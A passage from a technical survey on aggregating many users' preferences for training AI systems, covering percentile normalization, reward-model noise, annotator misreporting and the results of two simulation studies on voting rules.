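With many users, some of the noise cancels. Suppose 10 of 100 users rank A above B by 0.3, and the other 90 are indifferent but have random ranks. A's average rank should be 0.03 higher than B's, but the noise in that difference has a standard deviation of 0.039, so A wins only about 78 percent of the time.

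The noise cancels less if the reward models make similar mistakes, which is likely if they all start from the same language model. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a formula for the variance of an average of J errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ:

σ² · [1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J]

If the 90 indifferent users' errors have a correlation of 0.1, they cancel only as well as the errors of about 9 independent users, and A's chance of winning falls to about 60 percent.

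To detect the problem, a developer can split a user's comparisons at random into two halves, fit a reward model to each, and correlate the two models' ranks for the same reference outputs. A correlation near 0 means that the ranks are mostly noise. Because each model is fit to only half the data, a correlation of c corresponds to roughly 2c/(1 + c) for two models with full-sized datasets, so 0.2 would become 0.33. Refitting on the same comparisons with a different random seed is a weaker test, because both models learn the same noise in the data.

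Even separate halves can't reveal an error that both models share. Afrin and Shihab prove this for panels of AI judges. If every judge overrates long answers, their scores look exactly as they would if long answers were better. The developer therefore also needs new choices from the user, for example between outputs from the top and bottom quarters of the user's ranks. If the user picks the higher-ranked output only about half the time, the user is indifferent or the model is wrong, and in either case the ranks should get little weight.

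One way to reduce that weight is to shrink the ranks toward ½:

new rank = ½ + w · (F̂_i − ½)

If model error is the only concern, the best w is the correlation between the fitted ranks and the user's true ranks. This is roughly the square root of the correlation between two independently fitted models, since both contain errors. If the correlation between the two models is 0.04 for user 2, w is 0.2 and user 2's ranks become 0.46 for A and 0.54 for B. A then wins by 1.26 to 1.14.

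Shrinking has side effects under the other rules. With w = 0.2, no rank can fall below 0.4, so a user with strong preferences but too little data may lose the protection of a minimum percentile. Shrinking preserves each user's order, so it doesn't change the veto core. Under that rule, the developer would have to reduce the user's voting weight instead.

Correcting for error also doesn't reduce the influence of users who are nearly indifferent. With enough comparisons, the correlation between refitted models approaches 1 however small the user's preferences are, and w returns to 1. A developer who wants weak preferences to count for less has to decide how weak they must be. One option is to score an output by the average Bradley–Terry probability that the user would choose it over a reference output. User 2's scores would then be 0.4995 for A and 0.5005 for B. But these scores depend on the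 scale of the rewards, so doubling a user's rewards would increase that user's influence again.

### Equal percentiles need not mean equal satisfaction

Percentile normalization may seem neutral because it gives all users the same distribution of ranks, apart from ties. But treating equal ranks as equally good is itself an assumption about how users compare. Suppose user 1 is easy to please and would accept 95 percent of the reference outputs, while user 2 would accept only the best 30 percent:

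| | User 1's rank | User 2's rank | Average | Minimum | Users who accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.3 | Both |
| Output B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.6 | User 1 only |

B has the higher average and the higher minimum, but only A is acceptable to both users. A developer can check for this problem by asking users which outputs they would accept and comparing their answers at the same percentile.

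Afrin and Shihab argue that converting AI judges' scores to ranks doesn't by itself justify adding them across judges. They say the developer should instead calibrate each judge against a common target. For example, if answers at one judge's 80th percentile are correct 90 percent of the time and those at another's are correct 60 percent of the time, the calibrated scores would be 0.9 and 0.6. Isotonic calibration does this by fitting a curve that never decreases, so it preserves each judge's order, though it may create ties.

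This remedy depends on the judges all estimating the same quality. Users with different values aren't doing that, so they have no shared right answer to calibrate against. The developer could instead calibrate to whether each user finds an output acceptable, but users may mean different things by "acceptable", and a user could gain influence by pretending to be hard to please.

An ordinalist, who holds that only the order of a person's preferences has meaning, can answer that percentiles are votes, not measurements of welfare. An output's average percentile is its win rate against the reference outputs, regardless of how strong the users' preferences are. Giving every user the same set of ranks then divides influence equally, like giving everyone one vote.

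The answer works unless the developer claims more, such as that the average measures users' overall satisfaction or that the user with the lowest percentile is the worst off. The objection applies less to the veto core because it uses only each user's own ordering and the sizes of groups, without adding or comparing ranks between users. But giving users equal veto power is still a choice about fairness that can't be derived from the data.

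### Misreporting an order can still pay

Users can't gain by exaggerating the scale of their rewards, but a false order can change the winner under the minimum-percentile and veto rules as well as the Borda count. Suppose two users rank five equally likely reference outputs, and user 1 exaggerates a dislike of B and C:

| Output | User 1, honest | User 1, reported | User 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
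| B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With honest ranks, B has the highest minimum percentile. A, B and C tie for the highest average, and all are in the veto core at ε = 0. With the reported ranks, user 1's favorite, A, wins under all three rules.

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a limit on voting rules that pick one winner from voters' rankings without using chance. If voters can have any ranking and at least three options can win, then either one voter always decides the result or some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking.

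The theorem doesn't directly cover choosing a policy, because a policy can randomize and users judge it by expected return. Alamdari and colleagues conjecture that a similar result holds for policies. A theorem by Aanund Hylland supports the conjecture for a single prompt, where a policy is a lottery over outputs. With at least three outputs, a rule that lets no user gain by misreporting and always follows unanimous first choices must pick a user at random, with fixed probabilities, and produce that user's favorite.

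Alamdari and colleagues argue that inferring rewards from behavior would still make manipulation harder. The false reward function inferred from a user's actions would have to lead to a policy that the user likes better, and the user also loses something by acting against their own preferences.

The argument is weaker when the developer learns rewards from comparisons, because annotators give up nothing by clicking on the wrong answer. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single dishonest annotator can make the policy from one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, the annotator pretends to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. The paper also uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, with k annotators, any method immune to misreporting achieves at most 1/k of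 the best possible total reward in the worst case.

Adding up rewards puts no fixed limit on one annotator's influence, but averaging percentiles does. A user who prefers A to B already gives A a percentile at least as high as B's, and can't raise the gap above 1, so with n users, one user's lying adds at most 1/n to A's lead over B. With 100 users, if B leads A by more than 0.01, no single user who prefers A can reverse the result by lying. Ten such users acting together could overturn a lead of almost 0.1. Under the minimum-percentile rule, though, one user can make almost any output lose by claiming to like it least.

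Kleine Buening and colleagues propose taking the median of the annotators' estimated weights for each feature of the outputs. If three annotators give brevity weights of 1, 2 and 9, the third can't change the median by reporting 90 instead. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the gain from lying shrinks as the data grow, if policies can adjust each feature independently and the comparisons cover the features well. But doubling the second annotator's weights would move the median from 2 to 4, so the method depends on the scale of annotators' rewards.

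Discarding preference strength can also make it easier to get honest answers. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), if annotators can misreport only which output they prefer and not how strongly, ordinary training on pooled comparisons approaches a rule that decides separate issues by vote and gives annotators no reason to misreport. The result doesn't carry over to percentile ranks, because a user's rank for B depends on where they place D and E. It does show that giving less weight to users whose choices are inconsistent lets users gain influence by exaggerating their consistency.

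*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests treating data collection as part of the defense against dishonest reports, with the developer choosing the incentives, the comparisons and the aggregation rule together. Users who don't know the reference outputs or other users' preferences will find it hard to work out which lie would help them. The developer can also compare a user's reported ranking with the answers the user copies or acts on. A mismatch is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove dishonesty, since people also misjudge what they will find useful.

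## How the rules performed in simulations

Two simulation studies give some idea of how well aggregation rules usually perform, which proofs about their worst case don't show. Alamdari and colleagues compared rules for choosing a policy in a monitoring task, and Chooi and colleagues compared rules for choosing a political statement that many people can accept.

### One inspector and five warehouses

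Alamdari and colleagues simulated an inspector who watches over five warehouses. Each warehouse is normal, risky or having an incident, so there are 3⁵ = 243 states. At every step the inspector visits one warehouse or none, so there are six possible actions. A visit returns a warehouse to normal. Without a visit, a normal warehouse becomes risky with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8, and a risky one has an incident with another probability from the same range. An incident lasts until the inspector visits.

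Each user cares about some of the warehouses. User i loses ρ_i · w_j points for every step in which a warehouse j they care about has an incident and no inspector. Every user also loses 1 point per visit. The weight w_j depends on the warehouse and lies between 100 and 250. The multiplier ρ_i is random and lies between 0.25 and the number of users, so with ten users, the losses of two people who care about the same warehouse can differ 40-fold. The multiplier has almost no effect on which policies a user prefers, because the loss per visit is tiny compared with the penalties for incidents.

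The task had two versions, one with five users who each cared about a different warehouse and one with ten users who each cared about a random set of warehouses. Each version had ten random instances. The rules included the search for the highest minimum percentile (max-quantile), the Borda count and α-approval. For comparison, a utilitarian rule maximized the sum of users' raw returns, and an egalitarian rule raised the lowest raw return as far as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.

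### Measuring equality and welfare

To judge the resulting policies, Alamdari and colleagues applied min-max scaling to each user's return. Let u_i be the rescaled return. The Gini index measures how unequal these returns are:

Gini index = Σ_i Σ_j |u_i − u_j| / (2n · Σ_i u_i)

It is 0 when all users get the same return. It reaches (n − 1)/n when one user gets everything, which is 0.8 with five users. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns:

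Nash welfare = (u_1 · u_2 · … · u_n)^(1/n)

Higher is better, and a single user with a return of 0 brings it down to 0. Three invented policies for two users show why it helps to have both measures:

| User 1 | User 2 | Gini index | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.67 |

The Gini index gives the same score to a policy that serves both users badly and one that serves both fairly well. Nash welfare differs between them, but it also ranks the third policy above the second, although user 1 does worse under the third.

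### What the warehouse simulation found

The averages over ten instances were:

| Rule | Gini, 5 users | Nash, 5 users | Gini, 10 users | Nash, 10 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| 0.9-approval | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| 0.8-approval | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Egalitarian, raw returns | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
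| Utilitarian, raw returns | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |

Max-quantile gave the most equal results in both versions. With five users, its advantage over the Borda count is about the size of the standard error, so it may be due to chance. With ten users, the gap of 0.040 in the Gini index is nearly four standard errors. The Borda count had higher Nash welfare with ten users, but the difference of 0.033 is less than its standard error of about 0.035. These estimates assume that the two rules' errors are independent. If both rules faced the same ten instances, comparing them instance by instance would be more precise.

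The shortcut that Alamdari and colleagues used to compute the Borda count may also have made the rule look better than it is, because the shortcut excludes policies that sacrifice some users.

The utilitarian rule did worst with five users. Alamdari and colleagues describe it as almost ignoring one user, but the inequality in this case was greater than that description suggests. A policy that gave one of five users nothing and treated the other four equally would have a Gini index of only 0.2.

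The egalitarian rule, which is supposed to protect the worst-off user, also did badly because comparing raw returns misidentifies that user. Suppose one user loses 25 points for each step an incident lasts and another loses 500. Ignoring the points lost to visits, the rule favors equalizing their losses, so the first user's warehouse has incidents 20 times as often as the second's, for example 60 percent of the time versus 3 percent. With ten users, outcomes under the egalitarian rule were no more equal than under the utilitarian one.

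The two approval rules fell in between. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 made the results more equal, but Alamdari and colleagues report that at a threshold of 1, the winner was ideal for one user and ignored almost all the others.

### What the comparison leaves out

The utilitarian and egalitarian rules were at a disadvantage because they optimized raw returns but were scored on rescaled ones. Their poor results confirm that arbitrary scales distort sums and minimums. They don't show that percentiles work better than min-max or z-score scaling, because the simulations tested neither of those methods.

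Min-max scaling would have been a strong baseline. After finding each user's best and worst policy, a developer can maximize the lowest rescaled return with a linear program, without sampling 500,000 random policies. By construction, the worst-off user's rescaled return would be at least as high as under max-quantile. A policy that maximizes the Nash welfare of the rescaled returns would score highest in both Nash columns. Without these results, readers can't tell how close the percentile rules came to the best possible scores.

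The five-user version is a particularly weak test of percentiles against min-max scaling. The users' situations are nearly mirror images of each other, so their percentile curves should have similar shapes once the scales match. Users with equal percentiles would then have nearly equal rescaled returns.

The scoring also assumes that the multiplier ρ_i doesn't reflect real differences in how much users suffer. If a user with a multiplier of 10 did suffer 40 times as much as one with 0.25, a rule that favored the first user would be right. The simulation can't test this assumption, because its scoring ignores the multiplier by design.

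The percentiles themselves are also somewhat uncertain, because Alamdari and colleagues don't describe how they sampled the random policies used to compute the percentile curves. If they didn't sample uniformly from the occupancy polytope, the rules used a different reference distribution from the one in the theory.

### Simulated people ranking political statements

Chooi and colleagues started from 815 adult personas, detailed descriptions of fictional Americans that include their jobs, religion and politics. They picked six topics from a list of thirteen. Abortion, the Electoral College and healthcare divided the personas most, while policing, the environment and trust in elections divided them least.

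For each topic, Chooi and colleagues drew 100 personas and had the language model gpt-5-mini write one statement from each persona's point of view. The same model then played each persona and ranked all 100 statements by repeatedly picking the ten best and ten worst of those left. The aggregation rules chose winners using only 20 random personas and 20 random statements. Chooi and colleagues then measured each winner's critical ε against all 100 personas and all 100 statements. They repeated this up to 40 times per topic.

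The simulations compared the veto rule from *Computing the proportional veto core* with the Borda count, Schulze's method, plurality (the option with the most first choices wins) and instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices. The veto rule always picks a core member for the 20 personas and statements it is given.

| Rule | Mean critical ε, abortion | Mean critical ε, other topics | Winners in the core at ε = 0 |
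|---|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.0008 | 0 to 0.0014 | 92–100% |
| Borda count | 0.0075 | 0.0005 to 0.0025 | 83–98% |
| Schulze's method | 0.0108 | 0.0030 to 0.0040 | 75–88% |
| Instant runoff | 0.0203 | 0.0050 to 0.0233 | 43–75% |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0128 to 0.0460 | 23–63% |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0072 to 0.0108 | 58–74% |

The last column follows from the percentages that Chooi and colleagues report for critical ε below 0.01. With 100 personas and 100 statements, critical ε can only be a multiple of 0.01, so any value below 0.01 must be 0.

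Plurality did worse than a random pick on every topic. This is probably because, with 20 personas and 20 statements, a statement can win with a few first choices even if everyone else ranks it near the bottom. Instant-runoff voting, which also depends on first choices, did worse than a random pick on the Electoral College and policing.

Most of the other differences are small. A critical ε of 0.01 corresponds to one persona's vote out of 100, so even on abortion, the average winner under Schulze's method was only about one vote away from the core. The rare bad results matter more. On abortion, the 99th percentile of critical ε was 0.143 for both Schulze's method and the Borda count, compared with 0.016 for the veto rule. The Borda count can produce such results because it maximizes only the average rank, as *Computing the proportional veto core* points out.

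### An easy test, scored by the veto rule's own standard

The veto rule is designed to keep critical ε low, and given all 100 personas and statements, it would have a critical ε of 0 by definition. Its results therefore only show how little its critical ε rises when it is given 20 of each. They are still encouraging, because the worst-case formula requires about 10,800 statements to guarantee a critical ε of at most 0.1. But the veto rule's lead over the others is weak evidence of which rule is best overall. Scoring the winners by average percentile would have given the Borda count the same built-in advantage, and Chooi and colleagues don't report that measure.

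The test was also easy, because on most topics more than 70 percent of all statements were already in the core. This was probably partly because the prompt asked each persona for a "bridging statement" that looks for common ground. Even on abortion, the personas' average agreement with the statements was 6.2 out of 10, and on policing it was 8.9. Real users who wrote what they think would probably disagree more, and the rules' results might then differ more too.

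The simulated preferences are also noisy. When the model reasoned for longer before ranking, its new rankings correlated only about 0.80 with the old ones. Random errors make it harder for a group to agree on a common set of better statements, so they probably lower critical ε for every rule. Other ways of getting rankings were worse. When the model reasoned briefly and scored each statement, the resulting ranking almost exactly reversed the statements' order in the prompt, with a correlation of −0.99. Anyone who simulates users this way should shuffle the outputs and check for this effect.

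### Letting a language model write the compromise

A language model could also write a compromise itself instead of choosing one of the existing statements. Chooi and colleagues tried four versions, which differed in what the model knew about the personas. They then had the personas place each new statement in their rankings. They also repeated the test with only conservative personas and with only progressive ones. The results for abortion were:

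| Method | All personas | Conservative | Progressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.0008 | 0.0013 | 0.0000 |
| Model given only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 | 0.0185 |
| Model given 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 | 0.0095 |
| Model given 20 statements and 20 rankings | 0.0030 | 0.1980 | 0.0055 |
| Model given descriptions of 20 personas | 0.0030 | 0.1065 | 0.0058 |
| Random new statement | 0.0700 | 0.1360 | 0.2205 |

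With all personas, the model's statements were nearly as good as the veto rule's choices on this topic. Chooi and colleagues conclude that the model's statements do better than Schulze's method, but in their averages, all four versions did better only on abortion. One version did better on policing, and none did on the other four topics.

With conservative personas, the model given only the topic had a critical ε of 0.2775. A value that high could mean that all the personas preferred the same 28 percent of the statements to the model's. Three of the four versions did worse than a random new statement.

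Chooi and colleagues had expected the model to perform poorly here because developers train models to suit the general population. But a model given only the topic isn't told that the group is conservative, so it may write for a midpoint between left and right that doesn't match the middle of the group. The version given 20 statements and 20 rankings is a fairer comparison because it had the same information as the veto rule. Its critical ε was still 0.198, so a lack of information can't be the whole explanation.

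The bias varied by topic. The model given only the topic also served conservatives worse than progressives on the environment (0.084 against 0.004) and policing (0.023 against 0.005). It served progressives slightly worse on healthcare, and there was little difference on the remaining two topics, as Chooi and colleagues show in their appendix.

That appendix also covers models that chose an existing statement. Giving these models more information often made their choices worse. On abortion, a model that could pick any of the 100 statements had a mean critical ε of 0.0013, but the mean rose to 0.0593 when the model was also given 20 personas' rankings. A developer who already has users' rankings should therefore compute the winner with an explicit rule instead of showing the rankings to a language model.

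### Rankings from real people

Chooi and colleagues also ran the voting rules on real rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. This time the rules had data on every voter and every option, so the veto rule's critical ε had to be 0. The other rules ranked in the same order as with the personas, from the Borda count (best) to plurality (worst). The values in the middle column below are read from the scale of the charts in their appendix.

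| Data | Mean critical ε of the worst rule (plurality) | Random option |
|---|---|---|
| Electoral Reform Society elections | at most about 0.05 | 0.116 |
| Polish local elections | at most about 0.006 | 0.205 |
| Habermas Machine experiments | at most about 0.016 | 0.163 |
| Eurovision Song Contest | at most about 0.025 | 0.163 |

Unlike with the personas, even plurality did far better than a random pick. One difference is that the rules had complete information here. Real ballots may also include many options that hardly anyone likes, which would explain why a random option did so much worse.

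The Habermas Machine data are the most relevant, because they contain real people's rankings of model-written statements. They also weaken the case against Schulze's method, which the machine uses. The method's winners had a lower critical ε than plurality's, so on average they were at most about 0.016 away from the core. Schulze's method can in principle override a large minority, but these averages suggest that it seldom did so in the machine's experiments.

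### What neither study tests

The two studies can't be combined to find the best rule overall, because neither compared a guarantee for each user with a veto for groups on the same problem. Alamdari and colleagues define the veto core for policies but didn't simulate it, and Chooi and colleagues didn't include a rule that maximizes the minimum percentile.

Neither study used reward models learned from real users. The rules had each user's exact reward function in the warehouse task and complete rankings in the persona study. The simulations didn't include errors shared by several reward models, users with too little data, or ranks that are mostly noise, any of which could change the results. Neither study trained a language model on the combined percentiles. The rules selected policies for a small simulated task in one study and finished statements in the other, so the simulations can't show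 whether training would shift a model toward outputs that the reward models overrate.

The effect of the reference distribution also remains largely untested. Alamdari and colleagues used a single reference. Chooi and colleagues tried three other ways of producing the statements, such as giving the model only the topic or letting it read all 100 statements before writing a new one. They chose the persona method for their main results partly because it gave "a more interesting distribution", so the differences between rules may be smaller under the other methods. But each change replaced the candidates along with the reference. Testing whether the reference alone can change the winner would require ranking the same candidates against each set of statements.
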